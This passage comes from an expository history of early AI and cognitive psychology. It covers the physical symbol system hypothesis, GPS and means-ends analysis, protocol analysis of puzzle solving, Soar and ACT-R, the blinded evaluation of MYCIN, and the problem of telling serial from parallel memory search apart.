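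Minsky gave technical reasons in his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search comes first because a machine that can check a solution can in principle find one by trying everything. This is impractical for a problem like chess, where a complete search would involve some 10<sup>120</sup> move choices. A program therefore needs heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten the search.

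One obvious heuristic is hill-climbing, in which the machine repeatedly makes small changes to its settings and keeps those that improve its performance. Minsky accepted that this works when small changes bring small improvements. But he argued that in hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one. Performance then resembles a landscape of flat-topped mesas, where a machine taking small steps wanders without learning anything. In a footnote, he dismissed Ashby's ultrastability as little more than a machine's property of searching "until something stops it".

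This was a fair complaint about random search as a way to prove theorems. But Ashby had proposed ultrastability to explain how an organism keeps itself within safe limits, where the goal is to stop once things are stable. Minsky judged it by how useful it was for solving problems, which was the usual standard in AI by 1961.

### MacKay's theory of mind and Newell and Simon's

Donald MacKay, a British physicist working in cybernetics, wanted to go beyond simple adaptation and explain thought. In a 1952 lecture, published as *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953), he discussed how mental and physical descriptions of thought might be related. When McCarthy was planning Dartmouth, he counted MacKay among the scientists he knew to be interested in intelligent machines.

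MacKay's "The Epistemological Problem for Automata", published in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, edited by Shannon and McCarthy, addressed how a machine could form concepts that no designer had given it. MacKay's machine would respond to a signal from its senses by trying to imitate it internally, using feedback to reduce the mismatch. Recognising a triangle would mean finding the routine of movements that traces one. Successful routines would become more likely to recur, and routines that often occurred together would come to act as a unit. On this theory, a concept is a way of responding that the system has organised for itself.

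Newell and Simon called their theory information-processing psychology. Cordeschi (2008), in *Steps toward the synthetic method*, describes it as a deliberate attempt to get past the division between behaviourism, which related stimuli to responses, and Gestalt psychology, which emphasised organised wholes. For Newell and Simon, a theory of how someone solves a problem should be a program that solves it. The program describes thinking at a level between nerve cells and outward behaviour, so psychologists can postpone studying the nerve cells. Simon hoped that physiology would eventually explain the processes the program specified.

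MacKay tried to explain where symbols come from, whereas the Logic Theorist's programmers supplied its symbols and the rules for changing them. But MacKay's paper outlined a design, while Newell and Simon had a program that printed proofs, and anyone could run it and see where it failed.

They also had ideas in common. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the Logic Theorist as using "feedback of the results" of one choice to guide the next, which is a cybernetic idea applied to logic. Cordeschi, in *Steps toward the synthetic method*, declines to treat the two theories as opposing paradigms and recommends studying concrete examples instead.

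### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the assumption behind their work most exactly in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. By a symbol, Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, meant a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy them. Two further abilities matter most:

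- **Designation.** An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- **Interpretation.** The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

A program in a computer's memory meets the second condition, because the computer can read the instructions and execute them. Newell and Simon added completeness requirements, such as the ability to create any expression and hold an essentially unlimited number of them. A system that meets these requirements closely resembles a general-purpose computer.

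Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "General intelligent action" means action with the same scope as a human being's. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. A payroll computer is therefore not a counterexample, because nobody has organised it to show general intelligence.

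Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. They cited the growing range of tasks that programs could perform as evidence for sufficiency, and the success of symbolic models in explaining human thinking as evidence for necessity. They also counted the lack of specific competing theories as evidence, because they found the main candidates, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, too vague. This last argument is weaker than the others because MacKay's design and the neural networks of the 1950s belonged to neither school of psychology.

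The physical symbol system hypothesis made hardware seem irrelevant because it concerns how a system is organised. "Physical" means only that some material must carry the symbols, whether vacuum tubes, transistors or nerve cells. Programming practice supported this view, since Newell and Simon's list processing, which links symbols through stored addresses, let programmers build structures without regard to the underlying machine.

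Newell and Simon's definitions leave room for a body, but their typical tasks didn't require one. As they defined designation, an expression can refer to an object outside the machine, and a system needs sensors or motors for that. They also required intelligent behaviour to suit "the demands of the environment". However, Augusto (2021) notes in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* that they concentrated on human tasks such as theorem proving, which need no motor abilities. In a theorem prover, symbols mostly designate other symbols.

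A robot tortoise finding its hutch does not refute the hypothesis either. The tortoise has no expressions to interpret, but it also lacks general intelligence, and the claim of necessity covers only systems that have it. Someone who accepted the hypothesis could therefore admire Walter's robots and still see no reason to build one.

### Why symbols came to dominate

Cordeschi counts early advances in heuristic programming among the most important causes. The evidence is good, since the programs and their published results survive. By 1956 a symbolic program could prove theorems, which people find difficult. Rochester's revised networks also worked, but they tested whether cell assemblies would form, which in Hebb's theory happens well before anything like a proof. These results show why a young researcher might have preferred symbolic programs, though they do not show that networks or animal-like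 machines had reached their limits.

The available machines strengthened that preference. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, note that networks needed immense calculation even to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. With the computers of the time, network researchers could do only speculative neuroscience and psychology, while simple symbolic programs were becoming useful. Rochester's 63-neuron network supports this argument, which applies less well to Walter's tortoises because they needed no computer.

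The influence of funding is harder to judge. In notes to their papers, Minsky acknowledged support from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and Newell and Simon acknowledged the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the National Institutes of Mental Health. These notes show that symbolic AI had powerful backers, but not that the backers chose it over other approaches or disliked machines that move. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, lists visually controlled manipulation and "physical world problem-solving" first among its practical goals.

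The Dreyfuses more specifically describe a struggle for money between symbolic AI and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, and his brother Stuart was an expert in operations research. Minsky and Seymour Papert ran a laboratory at MIT that competed with the perceptron projects for funding. From about 1965 they circulated drafts of their book *Perceptrons*, published in 1969. It proved that a one-layer perceptron could not compute certain properties of an image, such as whether all its points are connected, without an absurd number of units. The proofs did not cover networks with several layers, but Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected that extension to be "sterile". According to the Dreyfuses, Rosenblatt then lost his funding, and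 by 1970 network research amounted to a few underfunded efforts.

Anyone can check what *Perceptrons* proved. The claim that it cost Rosenblatt his funding needs support from grant records, but the Dreyfuses present it as something that "everyone who knows the history of the field" could tell. The book also came too late to explain why symbolic AI got its start in the 1950s.

The evidence for personal rivalry is mostly recollection. The online encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* reports that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid cybernetics, with its emphasis on analogue feedback, and partly to avoid accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. McCarthy gave another reason in his 1987 account. Shannon had wanted a modest title for *Automata Studies*, many of the papers submitted seemed pedestrian, and McCarthy wanted the next project to "nail the flag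 to the mast". Both reasons may be true, but a dislike of arguing with Wiener is a better explanation for the name than for the twenty years of research that followed. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives and found the relationships between the three fields complex.

The Dreyfuses think money and rivalry were only the immediate causes, and that a philosophical tradition lay behind them. Descartes held that understanding consists of forming and combining representations, Hobbes held that reasoning is a kind of calculation, and Leibniz thought one could construct an alphabet of human thoughts. The Dreyfuses argue that AI researchers inherited from this tradition the belief that one can break any subject down into context-free elements and rules. This belief made symbolic successes look more important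 than they were, and made networks look unscientific because their units need not stand for anything in particular.

Some of this is documented. Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* of their "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" misconception, and Newell and Simon traced their hypothesis back to the logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell. But Newell and Simon said that only the first steps, up to Turing's work, came from theory. The later steps came from experience with computers, and list processing in particular came from trying to write intelligent programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein similarly describe the theory of the mind as a computer as a case of moving "from tools to theories". A shared tradition may explain why researchers found symbols natural, but philosophers had held these views for three centuries without building anything, and the change in the 1950s was that researchers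 had computers.

Steels (2007), in *Fifty Years of AI*, gives what he calls a very personal reconstruction, with much less conflict. In his account, AI had two sides from the beginning. Symbolic processing suited language and expert problem solving, while networks suited pattern recognition and the control of movement. The two developed in parallel, and symbolic work dominated roughly the first two decades because it had the early successes. The Dreyfuses think network research was suppressed before anyone had refuted it, whereas Steels thinks the balance shifted as results came in. Neither side is neutral, since Steels built AI systems and Hubert Dreyfus spent decades attacking them. Steels's account fits the 1950s better, when Rochester could work on networks at IBM and also help organise the Dartmouth workshop, but the Dreyfuses' account fits the late 1960s, when a proof about single-layer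 networks discouraged work on multilayer ones.

The Dreyfuses' division between symbols and networks also differs from the division between reasoning and animal behaviour. A perceptron that sorts patterns doesn't have to move around or recharge itself, as the robot tortoises did. Even if Rosenblatt's networks had prevailed over symbolic AI, researchers might not have built any more robots like the tortoises. When symbolic researchers built a mobile robot, Shakey, they used a planner to control it.

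## How were reasoning programs tested against people?

The Logic Theorist had passed a sufficiency test by proving theorems, but Newell and Simon wanted a theory of how people think, so they needed a process test, which checks whether a program reaches its answer by the same steps as a person.

The Logic Theorist was a poor candidate for a test against people, because its designers had taken most of its rules of thumb from introspection. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article based on the last chapter of their book of the same name, Simon and Newell concede that the evidence for its resemblance to human thinking was "slender". The evidence consisted of broad similarities. For instance, the program's success on a problem depended, like a student's, on which problems it had worked on before.

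In the late 1950s the team therefore asked college sophomores to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic. A transcript of such a session is called a verbal protocol. The team then wrote a new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to describe as closely as possible what the students said and wrote down.

### Means-ends analysis

GPS works on any problem that a programmer can state as objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

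The program's main procedure is means-ends analysis. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, illustrate it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car changes distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the shop does not know that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone. As an algorithm, the procedure runs like this:

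1. Compare the current object with the desired one and find the most important difference. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Look in a table for an operator that affects this kind of difference.
3. Check whether the operator accepts the current object. If it does not, set a subgoal of changing the object into a form that the operator accepts, and start again at step 1 with that subgoal.
4. Apply the operator, and return to step 1 with the new object.

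Step 3 makes the procedure recursive, since a subgoal can lead to further subgoals. To avoid going round in circles, the program uses a ranking of differences to work on the hardest first, and it rejects any subgoal that involves a difference no easier than the one it is already trying to remove.

In one problem, Newell and colleagues asked GPS to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where each letter stands for a statement. Three of the program's twelve rewriting rules matter here. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Rule 5 exchanges "A or B" for "not (not-A and not-B)". Rule 6 exchanges "A implies B" for "not-A or B".

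GPS starts by matching the two formulas. R is on the left of one and the right of the other, and a difference in the whole formula ranks above any difference inside its parts. The table lists Rule 1 for differences of position, so GPS applies it and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R".

Now the left-hand part contains "implies" where the target has "or". The table lists Rule 5 first for a difference of connective, but Rule 5 needs an "or" to work on. GPS would first have to change the connective, which is the difference Rule 5 was meant to remove, so it rejects the subgoal. The next operator in the table, Rule 6, turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", because two negations cancel. GPS then uses Rule 1 a second time to put Q in front of P, and finds no difference at the next match.

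| Formula | How GPS obtained it |
|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | Starting formula |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | Rule 1 on the whole formula |
| (P or Q) and R | Rule 6 on the left-hand part |
| (Q or P) and R | Rule 1 on the left-hand part |

This derivation has three steps and would look the same no matter who found it. GPS went through sixteen goals and subgoals to find it, including the abandoned attempt with Rule 5. A process test compares the record of those goals with what a student says while thinking aloud, to see whether the student mentions the same goals and the same dead end.

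GPS was called "General" because its procedure was separate from the subject matter. With different objects and operators, it could try to prove trigonometric identities. It needed 33 goals and subgoals to show that (tan + cot) × sin × cos = 1.

### GPS and the students

The 1959 paper did not assess how well GPS matched the students, leaving that to a later report. The researchers compared what the program and a student did on the same problem, then changed the program to match the student more closely.

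In 1971, Simon and Newell reported that means-ends analysis was prominent in people's attempts to prove theorems. The students' remarks often corresponded to decisions that a program using means-ends analysis has to make. For example, "It looks like Rule 7 would apply here" is a choice of operator, and calling an expression "too complicated to work with" is a judgement that the current formula is a bad place to continue from.

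Simon and Newell also reported a mismatch in planning. GPS had a second procedure that simplified a problem by dropping details such as the connectives, solved the simplified version, and used the solution as a plan for the original. The students similarly ignored details to concentrate on what they thought essential. But GPS kept its abstract formulas in a separate space from the real ones, while the students moved back and forth between the two without seeming to treat them as separate.

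Other puzzles caused GPS more trouble. Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist who went to Carnegie-Mellon University to learn Newell and Simon's methods, later wrote a history of the methods' decline, *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012). It cites James Greeno's 1974 study of a puzzle in which three hobbits and three orcs must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the orcs must never outnumber the hobbits on either bank. Greeno found that people built their solutions from short runs of correct forward moves, whereas GPS would have worked from a stack of subgoals, each reducing the difference between the current state and the final one.

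Simon and Newell had already lowered their claims for GPS. They wrote that means-ends analysis had been at the centre of their theory for about ten years, but that data from more tasks showed it was a special case of selective search, in which people use whatever information the problem offers about which direction is promising. Comparing their current position with a stated goal is one way to get that information. A logic exercise with a printed target and a numbered list of rules makes this comparison unusually easy, which is probably part of why GPS matched the students as well as it did.

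### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The most detailed process tests used cryptarithmetic, a kind of puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit. The best-known example came from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT
```

The solver starts out knowing that D is 5. The right-hand column is then 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E is either 0, or 9 with a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. R must be odd, because it is the last digit of L + L + 1. It must also be greater than 5, because the left-hand column adds G to 5 and the total has no seventh digit. E is already 9, so R is 7.

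Two As need a carried 1 to make 9, so A is 4. The two Ls and the 1 carried into their column must make 17 to supply that carry, so L is 8. The left-hand column then shows that G is 1. The remaining digits are 2, 3 and 6, and the column N + R = B works only if N is 6 and B is 3, so O is 2.

There are 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine letters. Someone who tried five a minute without a break would need about fifty days to try them all, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. Simon and Newell found that all their subjects filled in the letters in about the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and finally O.

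Simon and Newell inferred from this order that people work on one column at a time, choosing whichever has the fewest unknowns. Solvers write down each result immediately, so they have very little to remember. Simon and Newell count the order as evidence that people think serially, or one thing at a time, and that short-term memory is small.

The order is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the puzzle mostly determines it. Anyone who solves the puzzle without guessing has to find T before R and R before G, however they think. The agreement between solvers rules out blind trial and error, but it barely helps distinguish one sensible method from another. Simon and Newell themselves say that an adaptive system's behaviour mostly shows the structure of its task and hides almost all the detail of the system itself.

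Chess gave Simon and Newell better evidence, because people play it using a method that the task does not force on them. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, return to the position on the board, and follow another line. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of every promising position and continuing from whichever currently looks best. MATER, a program that George Baylor and Simon wrote to find checkmates, searched this way. People did not search this way in any of the tasks that Simon and Newell studied.

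They explained the difference by the limits of human memory. Separate experiments on recall suggested that short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and that storing one more in long-term memory takes five or ten seconds. A player who tried to keep MATER's list would spend most of the game memorising it. A program with human memory limits would have to search as de Groot's players did, and in this case a match between its search and theirs is evidence about the player as well as about chess.

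### Writing rules for one person

In 1967 Newell analysed the protocol of a single subject, S3, on the DONALD + GERALD puzzle, and the analysis later became a chapter of the 1972 book. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, set out how such an analysis proceeds:

1. The researcher transcribes the tape and cuts it into numbered segments, each about a single topic in the task.
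2. From the segments, the researcher works out the subject's problem space. This consists of the kinds of thing the subject can know about the puzzle and the operators that produce new knowledge. A simplified version for S3 had seven kinds of statement, such as "D equals 5", and four operators, one of which was processing a column.
3. The researcher draws a problem behaviour graph. Each box is a state of knowledge and each line is an operator that the subject applied to it. When the subject goes back to an earlier state, the graph starts a new row.
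4. The researcher writes production rules, which have the form "if this condition holds, do that". One of S3's rules was roughly: on learning something such as R = 7, find a column to work on and process it.
5. A computer runs the rules, and the researcher compares the resulting trace with the graph.

In Ohlsson's description of step 4, the researcher explains why someone applied a certain operator by collecting all the states in which they applied it and looking for features those states share. The researcher then writes a rule that the person uses the operator whenever these features are present.

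Much depends on the second step, where the researcher decides what the person was thinking about. Kurt VanLehn gave a problem to a nine-year-old girl who asked to be called Cathy. Three men named Large, Medium and Small weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. VanLehn (1988) reports in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* that almost everything Cathy said after the first moment concerned who would sail where. She never mentioned the total weight on a bank or in the boat. VanLehn therefore represented her knowledge as a list of which bank each man and the boat were on, and gave her one operator, sailing a permitted load across. He justified this choice by its simplicity and said that further experiments could refute it. His choice also assumes that Cathy left nothing important unsaid.

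Ohlsson names two measures of how good the finished set of rules is: the share of the person's steps that the rules cover, and the number of rules relative to the number of states. Neither means much without the other, because a researcher could cover every step by writing a new rule for each one, without explaining any of them.

S3's session shows why the last few steps took so many rules to cover. He processed the second column twice. The short set of rules that Waterman and Newell print as an illustration reproduces the beginning of his session but not this repetition. To cover it, they would have needed more rules for noticing that a step needed repeating and for repeating it. Those rules might describe a habit of S3's or just one moment of forgetfulness.

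The method had successes on puzzles like these. VanLehn reports that models in this tradition accounted for people's steps, their spoken comments, the time they took between steps, and even their eye movements.

### Can a protocol test the rules that came from it?

A researcher who writes rules to fit a protocol, then runs them and finds that they reproduce it, seems to have reasoned in a circle. Ohlsson, who had spent years doing such analyses, came to regard fitting individuals step by step as "overfitting theory to local and largely meaningless variations in data".

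The modellers answered that a production rule is general, so it applies beyond the steps that suggested it. If S3's rule says that he processes a column whenever he learns the value of a letter, then each time he later learns one and does something else counts against the rule. A small set of rules that covers a long protocol has therefore passed many such tests. The rules also have to run as a program. If they leave a gap in the reasoning that a description in ordinary language could skip over, the program will stop or do something the subject did not do. Some of the assumptions also come from outside the protocol, such as the memory limits that Simon and Newell took from experiments on recall.

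The person who codes a protocol may find in it what the theory predicts, which is another source of circularity. Waterman and Newell tried to remove it by writing a program, PAS-I, that used fixed rules to turn the transcript into a problem behaviour graph. They hoped this would make the analysis more objective. They could succeed only partly, because the program needed rules for interpreting what the subject said, and some of those rules were specific to how that subject talked.

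This answer rebuts the charge of circularity by showing that a good fit is not guaranteed, but it does not show that the rules would predict anything new. A researcher could test that directly by writing rules from one puzzle and using them to predict the same person's steps on the next. But people learn from the first puzzle, and VanLehn notes that the 1972 theory assumed little or no learning during problem solving. If the prediction failed, the researcher could not easily tell whether the rules had been wrong or the person had changed them.

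Predicting what a different person will do is harder still. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) expected people with similar training to use similar programs for the same task. Ohlsson reports that the evidence contradicted this, and that by 1984 Simon was among those who said so. In one task after another, different people used different kinds of strategies. In Ohlsson's own example, a puzzle about the order of coloured blocks in a stack, some subjects pictured the whole stack and read off the answer, while others used the clues to eliminate one colour after another. Psychologists cannot average such strategies the way they average reaction times.

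Ohlsson tried to solve this with a "strategy grammar", a set of rules that would generate all the strategies people used on a given kind of puzzle. It worked for the blocks, but he could not say what it had taught him about problem solving in general, and he never made another.

The work of analysing protocols also put researchers off. Ohlsson estimates that analysing one attempt at one problem takes ten to thirty hours. The analysis of one twenty-minute protocol fills 95 pages of the 1972 book, and Ohlsson himself once needed 46 pages for four minutes. By 2012 he knew of nobody who had recently published an analysis using the full method. Psychologists still collected verbal protocols, but they mostly counted how often certain kinds of remark occurred, which discards the order in which people made them.

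Simon and Newell also acknowledged that by 1970 they had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks, chess, logic and cryptarithmetic, all of them highly structured and symbolic. They acknowledged too that the theory started from a problem space without explaining how a person arrives at one. To show how much this leaves out, they used a tennis tournament in which 109 players enter and each loser drops out. The problem is to find the smallest number of matches that will produce a winner. Someone who thinks about possible draws faces an enormous search, but someone who notices that every match removes one player can see at once that it takes 108 matches to leave a winner.

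Some critics concluded that choosing the space was the real problem solving and that the search was a formality. Simon and Newell replied that, if so, a person's second chess problem or second cryptarithmetic puzzle would be trivial, and it is not. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain the tournament, and Simon and Newell called their own answers on the subject "fragmentary and conjectural".

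### Soar and ACT-R

If every person has a different strategy for every task, a general theory has to be about something other than strategies. Newell came to think that it should describe the fixed machinery that runs them, which psychologists call a cognitive architecture. This machinery is like a computer's processor, which stays the same while the programs vary. Augusto notes that, by Newell's account, Simon was rather sceptical about the scientific importance of architectures.

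Newell developed his architecture, Soar, with John Laird and others from the early 1980s. It still uses production rules and problem spaces, but adds a way to resolve impasses and learn from them, as Verschure and Althaus (1999) explain in *The study of learning and problem solving using artificial devices*. Soar reaches an impasse when no rule determines its next step. It turns the impasse into a subgoal with its own problem space and applies operators there until it finds a way through. It then combines the situation at the start of the impasse with the operator that worked and stores them as a new operator, a process called chunking, so that it can act at once when it next meets the same situation.

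Soar is easier to test than GPS in one respect, because it includes a claim about when people learn. If new rules come from impasses, someone who thinks aloud while learning should get stuck before each new rule appears. VanLehn later went through a 90-minute protocol line by line and found that only some of the learner's new rules followed an impasse. New rules also came into use gradually, in competition with the old ones, while a chunk in Soar is ready as soon as the program stores it. Even one such learner counts against the idea that all learning starts with an impasse, though one cannot settle how people in general learn. The analysis also partly answers the circularity objection, because VanLehn used the protocol to test a claim that already existed.

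Verschure and Althaus instead criticise Soar for building its chunks entirely from symbols and operators that its programmers supplied. It can therefore become faster and more skilful within its model of the world, but it can never go beyond that model. This is a serious limit for a theory of where knowledge comes from, though it matters less for a theory of how an adult gets better at a puzzle after reading the instructions.

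The psychologist John Anderson developed the other main architecture. Anderson (1993) argued that research on human problem solving would have benefited from ideas about learning, and that an inability to deal with variability had stunted it. His ACT* architecture extended Newell and Simon's theory to cover both. Its successor, ACT-R, also assigns a time to each recall of a fact and each use of a rule, so a modeller can compare the program with a group's average times and error rates as well as with one person's steps. This avoids the problem of averaging strategies.

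An architecture is also harder to overfit than a set of rules for S3, at least in principle, because its memory and learning mechanisms must stay the same across tasks. However, the modeller still has to supply the knowledge for each task, and can choose it knowing the results. Ohlsson thinks there are now several serious theories of the human architecture, but that the search for them drew researchers away from studying how people solve complicated problems.

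### MYCIN and a test of answers alone

Puzzles suited tests that compared how a program and a person solved a problem, because the instructions contain nearly everything the solver needs to know, whereas a physician draws on years of training. VanLehn wrote in 1988 that no model had yet matched an expert's steps, timing and eye movements as the puzzle models had matched those of puzzle solvers. Some programs solved expert problems competently, but they often relied on methods that human experts do not seem to use, such as very large searches.

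The builders of these programs, known as expert systems, could still test whether the answers were good. Researchers at Stanford did this with MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections. The results of an earlier evaluation were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second evaluation, in which the judges did not know which advice was MYCIN's.

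A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. All were infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each received a written summary of every patient up to the point of treatment. The eight people could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. They and MYCIN each prescribed a treatment for every case, and the treatment the hospital had given counted as a tenth prescription.

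Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The judges saw them in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, each judge first wrote their own recommendation, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Across all the cases, each prescriber received eighty ratings.

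| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
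| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but only by two ratings out of eighty. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, which is unsurprising given that the student scored 30 per cent, but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best of the specialists. Ten cases can support little more than their own conclusion that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists.

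The scores also depend on how much the judges agreed with one another. In one case of bacterial meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's advice as not acceptable. No prescriber could have satisfied all eight, which makes 65 per cent a better result than it sounds. Comparing MYCIN with human prescribers under the same judges was a sensible way to show this.

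Yu and colleagues did not present the evaluation as a test of MYCIN's reasoning process, and it is a very weak one. The judges saw a list of drugs, so they would have given the right drug the same mark even if the program had chosen it for the wrong reason. Two programs that worked in entirely different ways would also have received the same mark if they recommended the same drugs. MYCIN could explain its recommendations when a physician asked, but the judges did not see those explanations or compare them with a specialist's.

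Yu and colleagues suggested that the program did so well because it had a very detailed store of knowledge, taken largely from experienced specialists, and went through it systematically. They quote a saying among physicians that one has to think of a disease to recognise it, and point out that once somebody has entered a rare disease, MYCIN always has it available. The patient with tuberculous meningitis had headaches and other symptoms for a week before coming to hospital, which was a subtle clue. Of the seven prescriptions in the study that missed a treatable infection, five were for this patient, and people wrote all five. Perfect recall helped MYCIN give good advice, but it would count as a mismatch if the program were meant to model how physicians think.

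## Why is a theory of reasoning hard to test against natural minds?

The MYCIN study tested only answers, and testing reasoning is harder. Gershenson writes that theories of intelligence and mind are "very hard to contrast with the natural systems". He gives this as a reason to build artificial systems, but does not explain why the comparison is hard. In his next sentence he calls knowledge-based systems acceptable models of the processes of reasoned behaviour, which nobody could know without making that comparison.

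His remark covers several separate difficulties. Some have at least partial remedies, and most of them also arise with animals.

### Steps without outward signs

A theory of how an insect reaches a lamp has to explain its path, which a camera can record. A theory of how someone plans a trip has to explain mental steps such as recalling a timetable, ruling out a train and noticing that two appointments clash. The person may sit still throughout. A psychologist has to infer these steps from the person's answer, how long it took, where they looked, what they said and how blood flowed in their brain.

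Each of these records leaves a lot out. A response time is a single number for a process that may have dozens of steps. Eye movements show which part of a puzzle someone looked at, but not what they compared it with. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that take seconds, while some mental steps seem to take a few hundredths of a second.

### Two searches with the same timings

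Even very precise records may fit more than one mechanism. Philosophers and psychologists call this the identifiability problem, and the best-known example comes from memory research. In Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), people memorised a short list of symbols and then judged whether a test symbol was on it. Their average response time rose linearly with the length of the list. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test symbol with the remembered ones one at a time, at 25 to 30 symbols per second.

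The alternative is a parallel search, which works on all the symbols at once. Its capacity determines whether a longer list takes more time to search.

Suppose a serial search makes 25 comparisons per second, so each takes 40 milliseconds on average. Suppose also that comparison times follow an exponential distribution, meaning a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant no matter how long it has been running. Checking all four items on a list then takes 4 × 40 = 160 milliseconds on average.

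Now suppose a parallel search has the same total rate of 25 per second and divides it equally among the unfinished items:

1. It starts on all four items at once, each at a rate of 6.25 per second. Together the rates add up to 25, so the first item finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds.
2. The search reallocates its capacity to the other three items, which now run at about 8.33 per second each. The total is still 25, so the next item finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average.
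3. The remaining two items run at 12.5 per second each, and one of them finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average.
4. The last item gets the full rate of 25 per second and takes 40 milliseconds on average.

The average total is again 160 milliseconds. In both searches, the total is the sum of four independent waiting times, each with the same exponential distribution, so the finishing times have the same distribution, including a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds. A psychologist could not tell the two searches apart by their finishing times, even after timing a million trials.

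This table gives the average time for lists of different lengths. It also includes a parallel search with unlimited capacity, in which every item runs at 25 per second whatever the length of the list.

| Items on the list | Serial search | Parallel search sharing 25 per second | Parallel search with 25 per second for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
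| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

If a parallel search has unlimited capacity, search times still rise as items are added, because the search has to wait for its slowest item, but each added item raises them by less. Sternberg's times rose in a straight line, which was evidence against that kind of parallel search. The result did not rule out the large class of parallel models with limited capacity, as the mathematical psychologist James Townsend points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990). He had shown in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could mimic each other.

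Some psychologists kept calling such results serial because that seemed the simpler explanation. Townsend objected that people soon accept an unchallenged convention as fact, and that a question important enough to report on should be tested.

Other measurements can test it. Townsend (2016) points out in *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search* that rising search times fit both serial and parallel search, but times that stay flat as items are added rule out any reasonable serial model.

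Another way to test whether two mental operations run serially or in parallel is to slow each one separately, then both together. Suppose each operation takes 200 milliseconds and can be slowed by 50. If they are serial, slowing both adds 100 milliseconds to the total. If they run in parallel and the person has to wait for both, slowing both adds only 50, the same as slowing one. Real times vary, which blurs the contrast, but if such parallel operations are independent, the combined delay should still be smaller than the sum of the separate delays. The experimenter has to assume that each manipulation affects only one operation.

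Townsend, Mario Fific and Leslie Blaha later applied this kind of test to memory search. Indiana University reports that signs of serial search appeared when the items looked less alike, or when the experimenters presented them one at a time. People may therefore search memory differently under different conditions. The identifiability problem always concerns a particular kind of data, and a better experiment can sometimes solve it.

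### Images, descriptions and the same process

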